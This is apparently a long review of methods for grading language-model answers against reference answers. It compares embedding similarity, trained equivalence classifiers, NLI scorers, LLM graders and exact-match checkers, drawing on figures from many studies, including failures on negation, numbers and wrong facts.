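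| Encoder | Rank correlation with ratings | Pairs with cosine of at least 0.8 | Share of those that people also rated at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |

The encoder with the highest correlation, e5-base, is almost the worst at this threshold, and the one with the lowest correlation is the best. The training loss helps explain this. Tacheny notes that e5-base's developers used a temperature of 0.01, at which a similarity difference of 0.02 affects the loss as much as a difference of 0.2 does at a temperature of 0.1. An encoder can then achieve a low loss while giving nearly every pair a high similarity. A threshold chosen for one encoder is therefore unreliable for another.

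Tacheny corrects for this by fitting, for each encoder, an increasing function that converts cosine similarity into the expected human rating. Whichever encoder he used, 79% to 86% of the pairs with converted scores above 0.8 also had human ratings of at least 0.8. The converted scores no longer matched the ratings on two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions. An increasing function also never reverses the order of two pairs, so a wrong answer that is closer to the reference than a correct one stays closer.

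Correlations have other limitations as evidence. They depend on the mix of pairs, so a test full of obviously unrelated sentences can give a high correlation with few close calls. They also combine false positives and false negatives into one number, although one kind of error may matter much more than the other. Ratings of similarity also aren't judgments of correctness, since people may reasonably call "1988" and "1989" similar. The false-positive and false-negative rates at a stated threshold avoid these problems, as long as the test answers resemble the ones the tester will score.

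### Averages and thresholds

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, compared embedding similarity with judgments of correctness for 30,912 responses to medical questions. They removed the options from 2,576 multiple-choice questions and had twelve language models answer each one in their own words. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each response gave the same answer as the key. The average cosine similarity to the key was 0.695 for responses judged correct and 0.284 for those judged incorrect.

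This is a wide gap, but how well a threshold would sort the responses also depends on how much the scores vary within each group. Suppose both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same standard deviation, and the tester sets the threshold at 0.49, halfway between the averages. If the standard deviation is 0.10, about 2% of each group would fall on the wrong side. If it is 0.26, about 21% would, and Youden's J would be only 0.58.

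Nananukul and Kejriwal also report an AUROC of 0.871 for embedding similarity, which takes this variation into account. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the distributions are bell-shaped, an AUROC of 0.871 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.26, the less favourable of the two cases. The real distributions may have another shape, so the 21% is only a rough estimate.

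A simple measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight had an AUROC of 0.835. The answer keys averaged 3.4 words, which left little room for paraphrase. In a second task, models reconstructed a hidden question from its answer options, and the reference texts averaged 82 words. Both measures had lower AUROCs there, but the embedding's advantage over word overlap grew (0.734 against 0.631). This fits the argument that embeddings help most when the wording can vary, though the two tasks differ in more than text length.

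The study treats the grader's verdicts as correct because it was meant to check the grader against other measures. An independent expert, a veterinarian, reviewed 50 of the verdicts on medical answers and agreed with 49.

### Ranking against candidate answers

Aguirre, Caso and colleagues (2025), in *A-VERT*, avoid choosing a threshold by comparing each response with wrong answers as well as correct ones. Their method works in three steps:

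1. The tester prepares a group of correct targets and a group of wrong ones, including versions phrased as full sentences.
2. A model measures the similarity between the response and every target, and the program keeps the highest score in each group.
3. The response counts as correct if the higher of those two scores comes from the correct group.

For the Berlin Wall question, the wrong targets might include "1988". The response "1988" matches that target perfectly, so the method marks it wrong, however close it is to "1989".

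Aguirre and colleagues compared the method with human verdicts on 16,380 responses to two multiple-choice benchmarks and a set of short reasoning questions. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct responses accepted and the share of wrong responses rejected; doubling it and subtracting 1 gives J. The paper's headline accuracy of 96% comes from a reranker, a kind of cross-encoder, with a J of about 0.91. The five embedding models had balanced accuracies of 0.74 to 0.85, or a J between 0.48 and 0.69. The best of them rejected 18% of the correct responses, which, given its J, implies that it accepted about one in eight wrong ones. These figures slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because each model's best configuration was chosen on the same responses used to score it.

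This is more direct evidence than a correlation or a gap between averages, and it shows that embeddings can sort answers much better than chance when the tester supplies suitable alternatives. Multiple-choice questions come with wrong answers, but for the reasoning questions Aguirre and colleagues had to extract other possible answers from the code that generated the dataset. An essay or a summary can go wrong in too many ways to list, so the method is hardest to apply to the open-ended tasks where embedding distance is most appealing.

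## The case for a model that judges equivalence

Supporters of a third method object to scoring answers by similarity at all, whether of strings or embeddings. They think a tester needs to know whether the response means the same thing as the reference answer, given the question.

### Answer equivalence

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, turned this idea into a definition. For a given question and source passage, a response can stand in for the reference answer if it meets two conditions:

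1. It contains at least as much relevant information as the reference answer.
2. It adds nothing misleading and no excessive padding.

The relation is asymmetric because a response may add relevant detail to the reference answer but may not omit any from it. For a SQuAD question about why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, the reference answer is just "location". A response that mentions Warsaw's location on the border of several big floral regions passes because it adds detail. If that were the reference answer, the response "location" would fail. Token F1 and cosine similarity give the same score in both directions, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

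Equivalence also depends on the question. In another example, the question is which types of teachers are retiring the most, and the reference answer is "secondary school teachers". The response "secondary school" is equivalent because the question already mentions teachers. If the question were about schools, the two answers would not be equivalent. A method that compares only the two answers cannot distinguish these cases, however good its encoder is. Occasionally the passage matters too. In one case, "Queen Bees" matches the reference "women" only because the passage uses it as a metaphor.

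People can apply the definition consistently, at least to short answers. Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 ratings of SQuAD responses that didn't exactly match the reference. Two randomly chosen ratings of the same test example agreed 92% of the time.

### A small trained matcher

The same researchers started from BERT and trained a classifier called BEM (BERT matching) on 9,090 of the rated pairs. Like a cross-encoder, it takes the response, the reference answer and the question as a single input, but it learns from judgments of equivalence instead of ratings of similarity. On test pairs, BEM agreed with the human verdict 90% of the time. Token F1 agreed 83% of the time and BERTScore 71%, each with a threshold tuned on the training data.

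A symmetric version of BEM was right on only 85% of the test pairs, which supports the asymmetric definition. Giving the model the question as well as the two answers raised its accuracy from 89.3% to 90.7% on one system's responses. The gain is small, probably because few SQuAD pairs depend on the question as strongly as the one about teachers.

BEM was trained on answers copied from a passage, and Bulian and colleagues warn that it tends to accept extra detail even when a model may have invented it. This weakness also appears in its scores for newer answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) scored responses from five question-answering systems, including GPT-4. BEM gave the wrong responses an average score of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

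### Inference with a word-match flag

A natural-language-inference model estimates whether one text implies another. This one-directional test suits answer scoring because a good response should imply the reference answer but can include details that the reference doesn't imply.

*Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) attaches the question to both the response and the reference, then uses an existing inference model to estimate the probability that the response implies the reference. The model sometimes misses a correct answer inside a long response, so the paper adds a flag for whether the reference appears word for word in the response. A logistic regression fitted on 5,000 separate questions combines the two into a probability that the response is correct, and the response passes if this is above 0.5.

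They tested the method on 3,000 responses from five language models, using the majority verdict of three people as the truth. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 89.9%, level with GPT-4o as a grader. Its results table has lower figures, 84.5% for the combined method and 83.6% for GPT-4o, and a gap that small could be chance. About 73% of the responses were correct, so accepting everything would have scored 73%. The error rates are more informative, and they follow from the accuracy and F1 figures in the same table:

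| Scorer | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference model and flag | 12% | 17% | 0.71 |
| Inference model alone | 9% | 19% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 18% | 0.69 |
| BEM | 32% | 13% | 0.56 |

The flag accepts some correct responses that would otherwise be rejected, but it also accepts some wrong ones, so J barely changes. The performance comes mainly from the inference model, which uses a small fraction of GPT-4o's computation. The comparison may be unfair to GPT-4o, because it had to reply with a single 1 or 0 without reasoning first. Under the same restriction, the judgments of a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had almost no correlation with human judgments.

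### Answer matching with a language model

Chandak and colleagues use a general-purpose language model as the grader and call the method answer matching. The grader receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and is told to decide only whether the two answers match. The response may be more specific than the reference ("Labrador" for "dog"), but it must cover everything in the reference. The grader can reason step by step before it gives a final score of 0 or 1.

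The grader's instructions need as much care as the settings of a rule-based checker. In the Berlin Wall example, a competent grader should accept all three correct responses, including the full sentence and the spelled-out year. But Chandak and colleagues' prompt allows numeric answers to be off by up to 1%. Taken literally, that would let "1988" pass for "1989", a difference of only 0.05%.

The main argument for answer matching is that comparing two answers is usually easier than solving the problem. A judge without a reference answer has to know whether the response is right, while a grader with one only has to recognize a paraphrase or an equivalent form. Chandak and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each scorer's verdicts agreed with the truth, using Scott's π:

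π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is a² + (1 − a)², where a is the average of the two acceptance rates. If two scorers each accept half the responses and agree on 95% of them, π is 0.90. If each accepts 90% of the responses, the same 95% agreement gives a π of only 0.72, because chance agreement is higher.

The first test used responses to the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and treated a rule-based checker's verdicts as correct. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, reached a π of 0.97 when given the reference answer. DeepSeek-V3, which is about 400 times larger, reached 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it. Scoring the same model on a multiple-choice version of the problems gave only 0.26. These results show that a grader can reproduce a good checker's verdicts, but that alone is no reason to replace the checker.

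The case is stronger for answers in ordinary language, where no such checker exists. Chandak and colleagues removed the options from questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (198 very difficult science questions) and had four leading models answer in their own words. Two of the paper's authors independently compared 800 MMLU-Pro responses and 792 GPQA-Diamond responses with the reference answers, using web searches and calculators where necessary. They also marked whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

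On those questions, the larger recent graders agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without the reference answer did worse. For the strongest of them, more than 80% of the errors were false positives.

These results cover a limited range of questions because the filtering removed many in law, psychology and history, where answers are more often ambiguous, and every question with several different correct answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) suggests that this restriction matters. On 500 pairs of answers, giving a judge a reference answer raised its balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 (J from 0.29 to 0.84). On 310 summaries, where the reference is only one of many acceptable texts, the judge with a reference flagged more of the correct sentences. Under one of two ways of counting, this increase could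 have been due to chance, so the evidence of harm is weak, but there is little sign of a benefit.

### Changes in model rankings

The choice of scoring method can change how models rank against each other. Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models on the filtered questions, first by multiple choice and then by answer matching. With answer matching, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Scores on GPQA-Diamond also dropped by more than 20%, to 60% for the best models, so the benchmark was further from solved than its multiple-choice results suggested.

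A change in ranking doesn't show which ranking is right, but the human labels favour answer matching as a measure of what models can produce unaided. Switching the grader between DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B produced no statistically significant changes in the ranking.

### Checks of newer graders

Several studies compared graders with people on other kinds of answers. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) used 400 short answers to mathematical and factual questions. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked about facts that sources disagree on, so the grader had to decide whether a response gave all, some or none of the documented versions. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, scored longer answers on South Korean fire-safety law against official replies from the fire agency. *BLUEX v2* (2026)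 applied a checklist of criteria to written answers from Brazilian university entrance exams.

The table gives Cohen's kappa, a close relative of π that also corrects for chance agreement.

| Study | Grader | Grader with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 and 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.82 to 0.88 | – |
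| Chae and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.74 (from their table of verdicts) | 0.88 |
| *BLUEX v2* | Sabiá | 0.64 and 0.69 | 0.82 |

Model graders agree nearly perfectly with people on short answers and less on longer or more complicated ones. The grading models also differ, so the table can't separate the effect of the task from that of the model. But the people who graded legal and exam answers agreed with one another clearly more than with the model, so ambiguity in the answers can't explain the whole gap.

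On the short answers, Gemini's agreement with one annotator was 0.97 for its own responses and 0.98 for GPT-4o's, so it didn't seem to favour its own. Pan and colleagues' grader ranked four leading models in the same order as the human annotators, and its figures for complete answers averaged only 1.4 percentage points higher than theirs.

### Incomplete and disputed references

If a list of reference answers is incomplete or out of date, a grader that follows it exactly will reject correct answers that are missing from it. Feng and colleagues measured this by having people look up the facts for 400 responses instead of comparing the responses with the references. On a scale from 0 to 1, three DeepSeek graders that used only the references took an average of 0.16 to 0.20 points off correct answers and gave wrong answers an average of 0.03 to 0.07.

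The proposed remedy is a grader called FactForm. It generally accepts a response that matches a reference, and otherwise consults a short note based on Wikipedia. It searches for evidence using only the question, so a wrong response can't influence what it finds. The average loss on correct answers fell to 0.08, while wrong answers received 0.07. However, on answers labeled correct in the dataset, the simplest reference-only grader was more accurate than FactForm. Where a reference list is complete and current, the extra search may not be worth doing.

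A grader can also have the opposite problem and ignore the reference when it conflicts with the answer the grader would give. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told the graders to judge responses against whatever reference they received. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, where guessing would give 50%. In most of its errors, it rejected a response that agreed with the new reference.

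This matters for benchmarks whose reference answers have changed since the grader was trained or describe a fictional world. The paper concludes that greater capability doesn't solve the problem, but its results for newer models are more encouraging. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 percentage points in the main tests, and a version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering lost far less than the version that doesn't.

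### Lenient and strict graders

A common complaint is that graders accept too much. In *BLUEX v2*, the most frequent grading error was crediting a criterion that people considered unmet. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of memory in chat systems, found that people disagreed with seven of 100 randomly sampled verdicts and were stricter than the grader in six of those. One group of responses began with a statement that nothing relevant had been found, then gave general advice that happened to contain the reference answer. A literal comparison credits such a response, although the response is little evidence that the model remembered anything. Some graders even accept responses that are empty or have no real content, which is more dangerous when a model trains on the score.

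Model judges aren't always lenient, though. In Chae and colleagues' study of fire-safety answers, GPT-4o rejected 15% of the responses that people accepted and accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. Measured accuracy was therefore 62% by GPT-4o's judgment and 72% by human judgment. GPT-4o tended to mark responses down for giving more detail than the official replies, which were often brief. The asymmetric definition of equivalence would allow that extra detail, but GPT-4o was told to judge whether the response was correct and sufficiently comprehensive, not that extra detail was acceptable.

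The direction of the error therefore depends on the instructions and the references as well as the grader. A tester can estimate both error rates from a sample marked by people, then correct the average score as described earlier. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, takes the median mark of three graders from different developers. It also gives the graders control answers, including one that only repeats the facts of the case. A good mark for that answer would show that a grader is lenient, without any human marking.

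### Updates and cost

A company can change a hosted model without notice, so the same response may get a different verdict later. Feng and colleagues recorded the identifier that DeepSeek's service attached to each reply, which at least lets a tester detect a change. Chandak and colleagues recommend fixing one grader for everyone who uses a benchmark. Open-weight models make this practical because testers can keep a copy and the models are now good enough at matching responses to reference answers.

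Repeated runs of a grader can also give different scores. For the reference-only DeepSeek graders, two runs differed by an average of 0.016 to 0.021 on the scale from 0 to 1. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but doesn't remove errors that the grader makes every time.

Model graders cost more than string comparison, but the cost is small for testing. Feng and colleagues put the list price of a reference-based verdict at about $0.0008, or $8 for 10,000 answers, compared with $0.0034 for FactForm with two runs. Chandak and colleagues found that most of the cost of a test comes from generating the responses. Models wrote longer responses when they saw answer options, often because they solved the problem first and then checked each option. As a result, answer matching cost no more in total than multiple choice when DeepSeek-V3 was the grader, and could cost less with Llama 4 Scout.

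## How many correct answers exact match rejects

Defenders of exact match accept that it sometimes rejects correct answers, but they disagree with its critics about how often this happens and whether it changes which model scores highest.

### Two re-gradings by hand

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, re-graded twelve systems' answers to 301 questions from NQ-open. Ten systems looked up passages in Wikipedia. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. One saw only the question, and the other also saw 64 sample questions with answers. Two annotators judged whether each answer was correct, without knowing which system had written it, and a third settled their disagreements.

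When InstructGPT was given only the question, exact match scored it at 12.6% and people scored it at 71.4%, so exact match rejected 82% of its correct answers. The model tended to reply with long statements. Exact match rejected 55% of the correct answers from the version that had sample answers to imitate, and between 22% and 31% of those from each of the ten systems that used Wikipedia.

Because of these differences, exact match ranked the models differently from human evaluation, with a rank correlation of only 0.23. Most of the disagreement came from the two versions of InstructGPT. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published accuracies is 0.66.

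People accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Of these, 50.3% meant the same as a gold answer, 20.6% answered questions with more correct answers than the gold list contained, and 15.0% were more or less detailed than the gold answer, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". Some of these verdicts are debatable. The annotators disagreed on 13.6% of all the answers, and the paper treats "1524" and "the 16th century" as equivalent. Under Bulian and colleagues' definition, they are equivalent only if the century is the reference answer.

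Looser string rules ranked systems more accurately than exact match did. Kamalloo and colleagues also tested seven of the systems on 444 older questions whose gold answers are regular expressions, patterns that can match several wordings. Scoring with these patterns put the systems 9.9 points too low on average but produced the same ranking as human judgment, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. A rule that is too strict can therefore still rank similar systems correctly.

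*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compared string matching with human judgment on answers from five systems. It used 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-open, and 1,938 from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The rejection rates below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| System | Natural Questions, people | Natural Questions, strings | Correct answers rejected, Natural Questions | Correct answers rejected, TriviaQA |
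|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 79.9% | 65.4% | 20% | 10% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 78.8% | 61.8% | 22% | 9% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73.0% | 57.9% | 24% | 9% |
| DPR + FiD (looks up passages) | 68.9% | 59.2% | 15% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 50.7% | 23% | 10% |

On Natural Questions, string matching ranked DPR + FiD above ChatGPT-3.5, but human judges ranked it below. On TriviaQA, where string matching rejected about the same share of each of the five systems' correct answers, both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

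The swap is weaker evidence against exact match than it looks, because the systems were scored by different rules. DPR + FiD's answers had to match a gold answer exactly, while the other four systems' responses only had to contain one. The paper also reports a second set of human scores that ranks the systems differently, although the paper's accuracy and F1 figures are consistent with the set in the table.

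### Current checkers

Current mathematics checkers accept more forms of a correct answer than SQuAD's script does. Their errors are usually reported as precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. Recall is 1 minus the false-negative rate.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the precision and recall of three common checkers on four mathematics datasets, using responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, which agreed closely with people's on 1,000 examples (a kappa of 0.93). Precision was at least 0.99 throughout. Recall was lower and fell sharply on a broader dataset that includes physics and finance.

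| Checker | Recall, average of four mathematics datasets | Recall, hardest of the four | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

A checker's false-positive rate can be higher than its precision suggests. If a model is right 80% of the time, a checker with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.93 accepts about 4% of its wrong answers. False negatives are still the larger problem here. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result from Cai and colleagues (2025), whose rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a set of 500 competition problems and accepted no wrong ones.

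*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure. Of 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected, two language models agreed that 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual review of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, not of all responses as the paper's abstract says. The model under test had written about a million responses, four to each of more than 250,000 problems, so the 87,000 were roughly 10% or more of its correct answers. This is in line with the other figures for mathematics.

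Xin instead measured the share of equivalent rewrites that a checker accepts. A program rewrote gold answers without changing their meaning, and the four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the results. Math-Verify's default configuration accepted 79.9%, and one of the rewrites it rejected was the fraction 1/2 followed by a full stop. A simple string cleaner had the highest rate, but the rates count only the kinds of rewrite each checker is meant to handle. The string cleaner rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, which its rate leaves out. Real responses contain these variants at different rates than the test did, so the audit shows how much the choice of checker matters, but not how many correct answers a benchmark marks wrong.

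Exact match also rejects correct computer code. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) had models write queries for Joern, a tool that searches source code. For one 72-billion-parameter model, 26.7% of the queries were identical to the reference query, but 43.3% returned the same results when run. Exact match rejected 10 of the 26 queries that returned the right results. The sample is small, at 20 tasks with three attempts each, and a flawed query can return the right results by luck.

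### Causes of rejection

The table gives an example of each main cause.

| Cause | Reference answer | Rejected response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation | π/4 | 45° | Huang and colleagues |
| Units | 18.8° | 18.8 | Xu and colleagues |
| Extra words | 1995 | Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995 | Kamalloo and colleagues |
| Ordinary language | Any odd number of participants | odd | Xu and colleagues |
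| Failed extraction | 1/9 | So it's 1/9 | Hugging Face |
| Incomplete gold answers | Peking | Jicheng (also a former name of Beijing) | Kamalloo and colleagues |

In Xu and colleagues' audit of mathematics answers, ordinary language was the most common cause of correct answers being rejected, followed by formatting and then notation. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

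Gold answers can also be wrong. NQ-open gives "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, but Kamalloo and colleagues give "Mestizos". Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Zhu and Kang (2026) set out to collect a model's wrong answers. Of the answers collected, 16.4% were correct but had been marked wrong because the gold answers were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

Several of these rejections are mistakes only because of what the question asks. "18.8" is correct if the question asks for degrees, but a rule that always ignored units would also accept "18.8 radians".

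### Fixed formats and better rules

Defenders of exact match often reply that testers should tell models what format to use and write better rules. This works well for failed extraction, extra words, punctuation and units. For example, a question can ask for an angle in degrees and tell the model to put its final answer in a box, separate from any explanation. Better rules also handle much of the variation in notation. A program can easily convert π/4 to 45° if its rules treat both as angles.

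The old checker on Hugging Face's leaderboard looked for the answer in a set closing sentence, which the prompt demonstrated in five worked examples. Many models boxed their answers instead. Replacing the checker with Math-Verify raised the average score by 4.66 points, or 61 problems out of 1,324.

When a test requires a particular format, its score also depends on whether the model follows that format. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a user of the site, ChuckMcSneed, asked why that model's mathematics score was so low. The maintainers replied that answers outside the expected format didn't count, even if they were mathematically correct. That policy is reasonable for a test of following instructions, but it makes the score a poor measure of mathematical ability.

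Narasimhan's experiment shows the same trade-off. When models had to fill in a fixed form, which a program then turned into a query, the gap between string-match and result-match scores shrank. The two larger models always produced a valid form. The two smaller ones failed to do so 35% and 47% of the time, so their scores partly reflected difficulty filling in the form.

Putting the answer in a box and improving the checker's rules both help little when answers are in ordinary language. Every response in Xu and colleagues' audit had its answer in a box, and the checker still rejected 87,000 correct ones. Better rules help with mathematics, where the share of correct answers rejected in Huang and colleagues' tests fell from 14% with the weakest checker to 7% with the strongest. On general science, even the best checker rejected 42% of the correct answers.

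Neither remedy fixes incomplete or incorrect gold answers, because the fault is in the answer list. Graders don't fix them reliably either. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, GPT-4 still rejected 137 of the 493 correct answers that exact match had missed, and it did little better than exact match on ambiguous questions and wrong gold answers. The tester has to correct the answer list or drop the question.

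### Effects on rankings

When a checker accepts almost no wrong answers, the formula for measured accuracy becomes very simple:

measured accuracy ≈ recall × true accuracy

If exact match accepts the same share of each model's correct answers, the models' ranking doesn't change, but the gaps between their scores shrink and detecting them takes more questions.

The ranking of models can change if the checker's recall differs between them. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and the checker accepts 92% of its correct answers, while another is right 77% of the time and the checker accepts 97% of its correct answers. The first scores 73.6% and the second 74.7%, so the less accurate model ranks higher.

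Recall differs between models for two main reasons, which affect rankings differently. One is that models get different questions right. Huang and colleagues found lower recall for stronger models, which they attribute to difficult problems that only those models can solve and whose answers the rules then wrongly reject. The stronger model loses some of its extra credit through such rejections. But if it also solves everything the weaker model does, and writes those answers in an equally acceptable form, it still can't score lower than the weaker model.

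The other source is the way a model writes its answers, which can reverse a ranking. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, changing the checker more than doubled the scores of Qwen models and nearly tripled those of DeepSeek models, whose answers were usually in boxes that the old checker couldn't parse. Some models rose 200 places or more, although the average gain was only 4.66 points.

The wording of the prompt can have a similar effect, since it influences how models phrase their answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared the rankings of four open models under different prompts. The correlation between rankings from different prompts was only 0.31 with rule-based matching, but 0.92 with a language model as the judge. With only four models, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. Even so, much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts seems to have come from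 the rule-based matching.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The 2023 re-gradings used human labels, but the systems they graded are now old. Huang et al. and Xu et al. tested modern checkers, but mainly on small open models, and other models supplied most of the labels. A more decisive study would give current models from several developers the same questions and format instructions. People would then judge the rejected responses and a sample of the accepted ones, so that the study could report a false-negative rate for each model and each cause.

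Such a study would need only 1,000 correct responses per model to estimate the difference in recall between two models to within about 2.2 percentage points, assuming a recall of about 0.93. Exact match would be good enough for ranking models if recall hardly varied between them, even where it understated every score. But if recall varied more than true accuracy did, testers would need a different scorer to tell which model was better.

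## Whether a high cosine score means the facts are right

Embedding distance can accept many correct answers that exact match rejects, but it can also accept wrong ones. A fluent answer with one wrong fact may have almost the same embedding as the reference answer. Researchers have measured this problem in several ways, and their results depend a lot on which texts they compare.

### Small edits and large rewrites

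Changing a single word is often enough to change a fact. Replacing "withhold" with "administer" in "withhold the study drug" reverses the instruction, while "do not give participants the medication" keeps the meaning but changes nearly every word. A false text can therefore be worded much more like the reference than a true one.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured this difference with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. "Withhold the drug" and "administer the drug" share two words out of four, for an index of 0.5. In Frias's texts, reversed instructions had an average index of about 0.72 with the original, while faithful full rewrites had about 0.06.

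An embedding represents a text's topic, wording, style and facts in one vector, and cosine similarity compares two vectors with a single number. Two texts that differ in one fact usually agree on almost everything else, so their similarity stays high. Deng and colleagues showed this with 1,000 versions of a sentence about a shareholder that differed only in the size of the holding. Consecutive versions had similarities close to 1, and the holding sizes were easier to tell apart without the surrounding sentence.

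Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* that encoders learn what words mean from the words around them. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences, so they can end up with similar vectors.

The wrong fact may still leave a trace in the vector. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied text encoders that match captions with images, and found that adding "not" moved a text's vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. If the two vectors have equal lengths, their cosine similarity is then:

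1 − 0.31² / 2 ≈ 0.95

The embedding contains information about the negation, but the cosine barely changes. A method that tested for the direction representing negation might detect it, but cosine similarity gives that direction no special weight.

As the Berlin Wall example showed, no threshold can accept a correct answer and reject a wrong one that scores higher. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) makes the same point about systems that reuse stored answers for similar questions.

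### Negation, numbers and names

Negation is the best-known example. Using MPNet, a common encoder, Truong and colleagues found that "Global warming is real" had a similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax", but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), which used embeddings to compare models' entries with reference entries, warns that "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" may also receive a high similarity. In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found the same problem with "No meat" and "Meat included", which they attributed to the shared word.

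Other changes may be harder to detect. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) altered English texts by adding a negation, swapping who did something with whom it was done to, replacing a word with its opposite, or replacing a word with a broader term, such as "bird" for "penguin". An encoder passed if it placed a translation of the original text closer to the original than to the altered version. The method extends *Sentence Smith* (2025), which made such edits to test encoders in English.

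Negation was the easiest change to detect on all three datasets, and the other three kinds of change were about equally hard. Accuracy was about 15% lower on paragraphs with one changed sentence than on single sentences, which suggests that a wrong fact is easier to miss in a long answer. All the encoders had fewer than 600 million parameters and had to work across languages, so larger encoders comparing two English texts might do better.

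Embedding distance is poor at detecting wrong numbers. Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. When the question was who owns over 15% of a company, for example, the answers gave stakes of 20% and 5%. The 13 encoders placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result was 74%, for one encoder on numbers such as 0.8, while the average for four-digit numbers was exactly 50%.

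This test is harder than scoring an answer against a gold answer, because the encoder has to represent that 20 is more than 15. If the gold answer were 20%, the encoder would only have to place an answer of 20% closer to it than an answer of 5%. The 54% therefore probably understates how well embeddings would do at scoring, though the high similarities between the shareholder sentences show that small numerical errors are hard to detect in scoring too.

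Encoders can also miss names and objects. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tested them on searches of image captions. Some encoders failed to find captions that contained the exact search words, and a search for "purple flower" returned captions about purple butterflies. The best encoder scored 87 on a ranking measure, compared with 98 for people on a sample of the searches.

### A test that sets facts against wording

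Adeola (2026) built FOF-Bench, the benchmark in *Focus On Facts*, from passages of Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, short stories and logic exercises. For each passage, a language model wrote a faithful rewrite in a different style and a near-copy with one altered fact. One near-copy, for example, changed the magnesium surface in a calculation to a beryllium surface. An encoder passes an item if it places the faithful rewrite closer to the original than the near-copy is.

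Adeola tested F2LLM-v2-80M, a small encoder with 80 million parameters, on 8,327 items. In 99.58% of them, the altered near-copy scored as more similar to the original than the faithful rewrite did. The average similarity was 0.9919 for the near-copies and 0.8269 for the faithful rewrites. The encoder responded to wording so consistently that reversing its scores would have separated the two groups almost perfectly (AUROC 0.007).

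The rewrites were also longer, averaging 574 words, about five times as many as the originals or the near-copies. Longer text could lower the similarity even if every fact were right, and Adeola's check shows that length did matter. The near-copy's average lead was 0.12 among the quarter of rewrites with the least expansion (less than 3.6 times) and 0.22 among the quarter with the most (at least 6.7 times).

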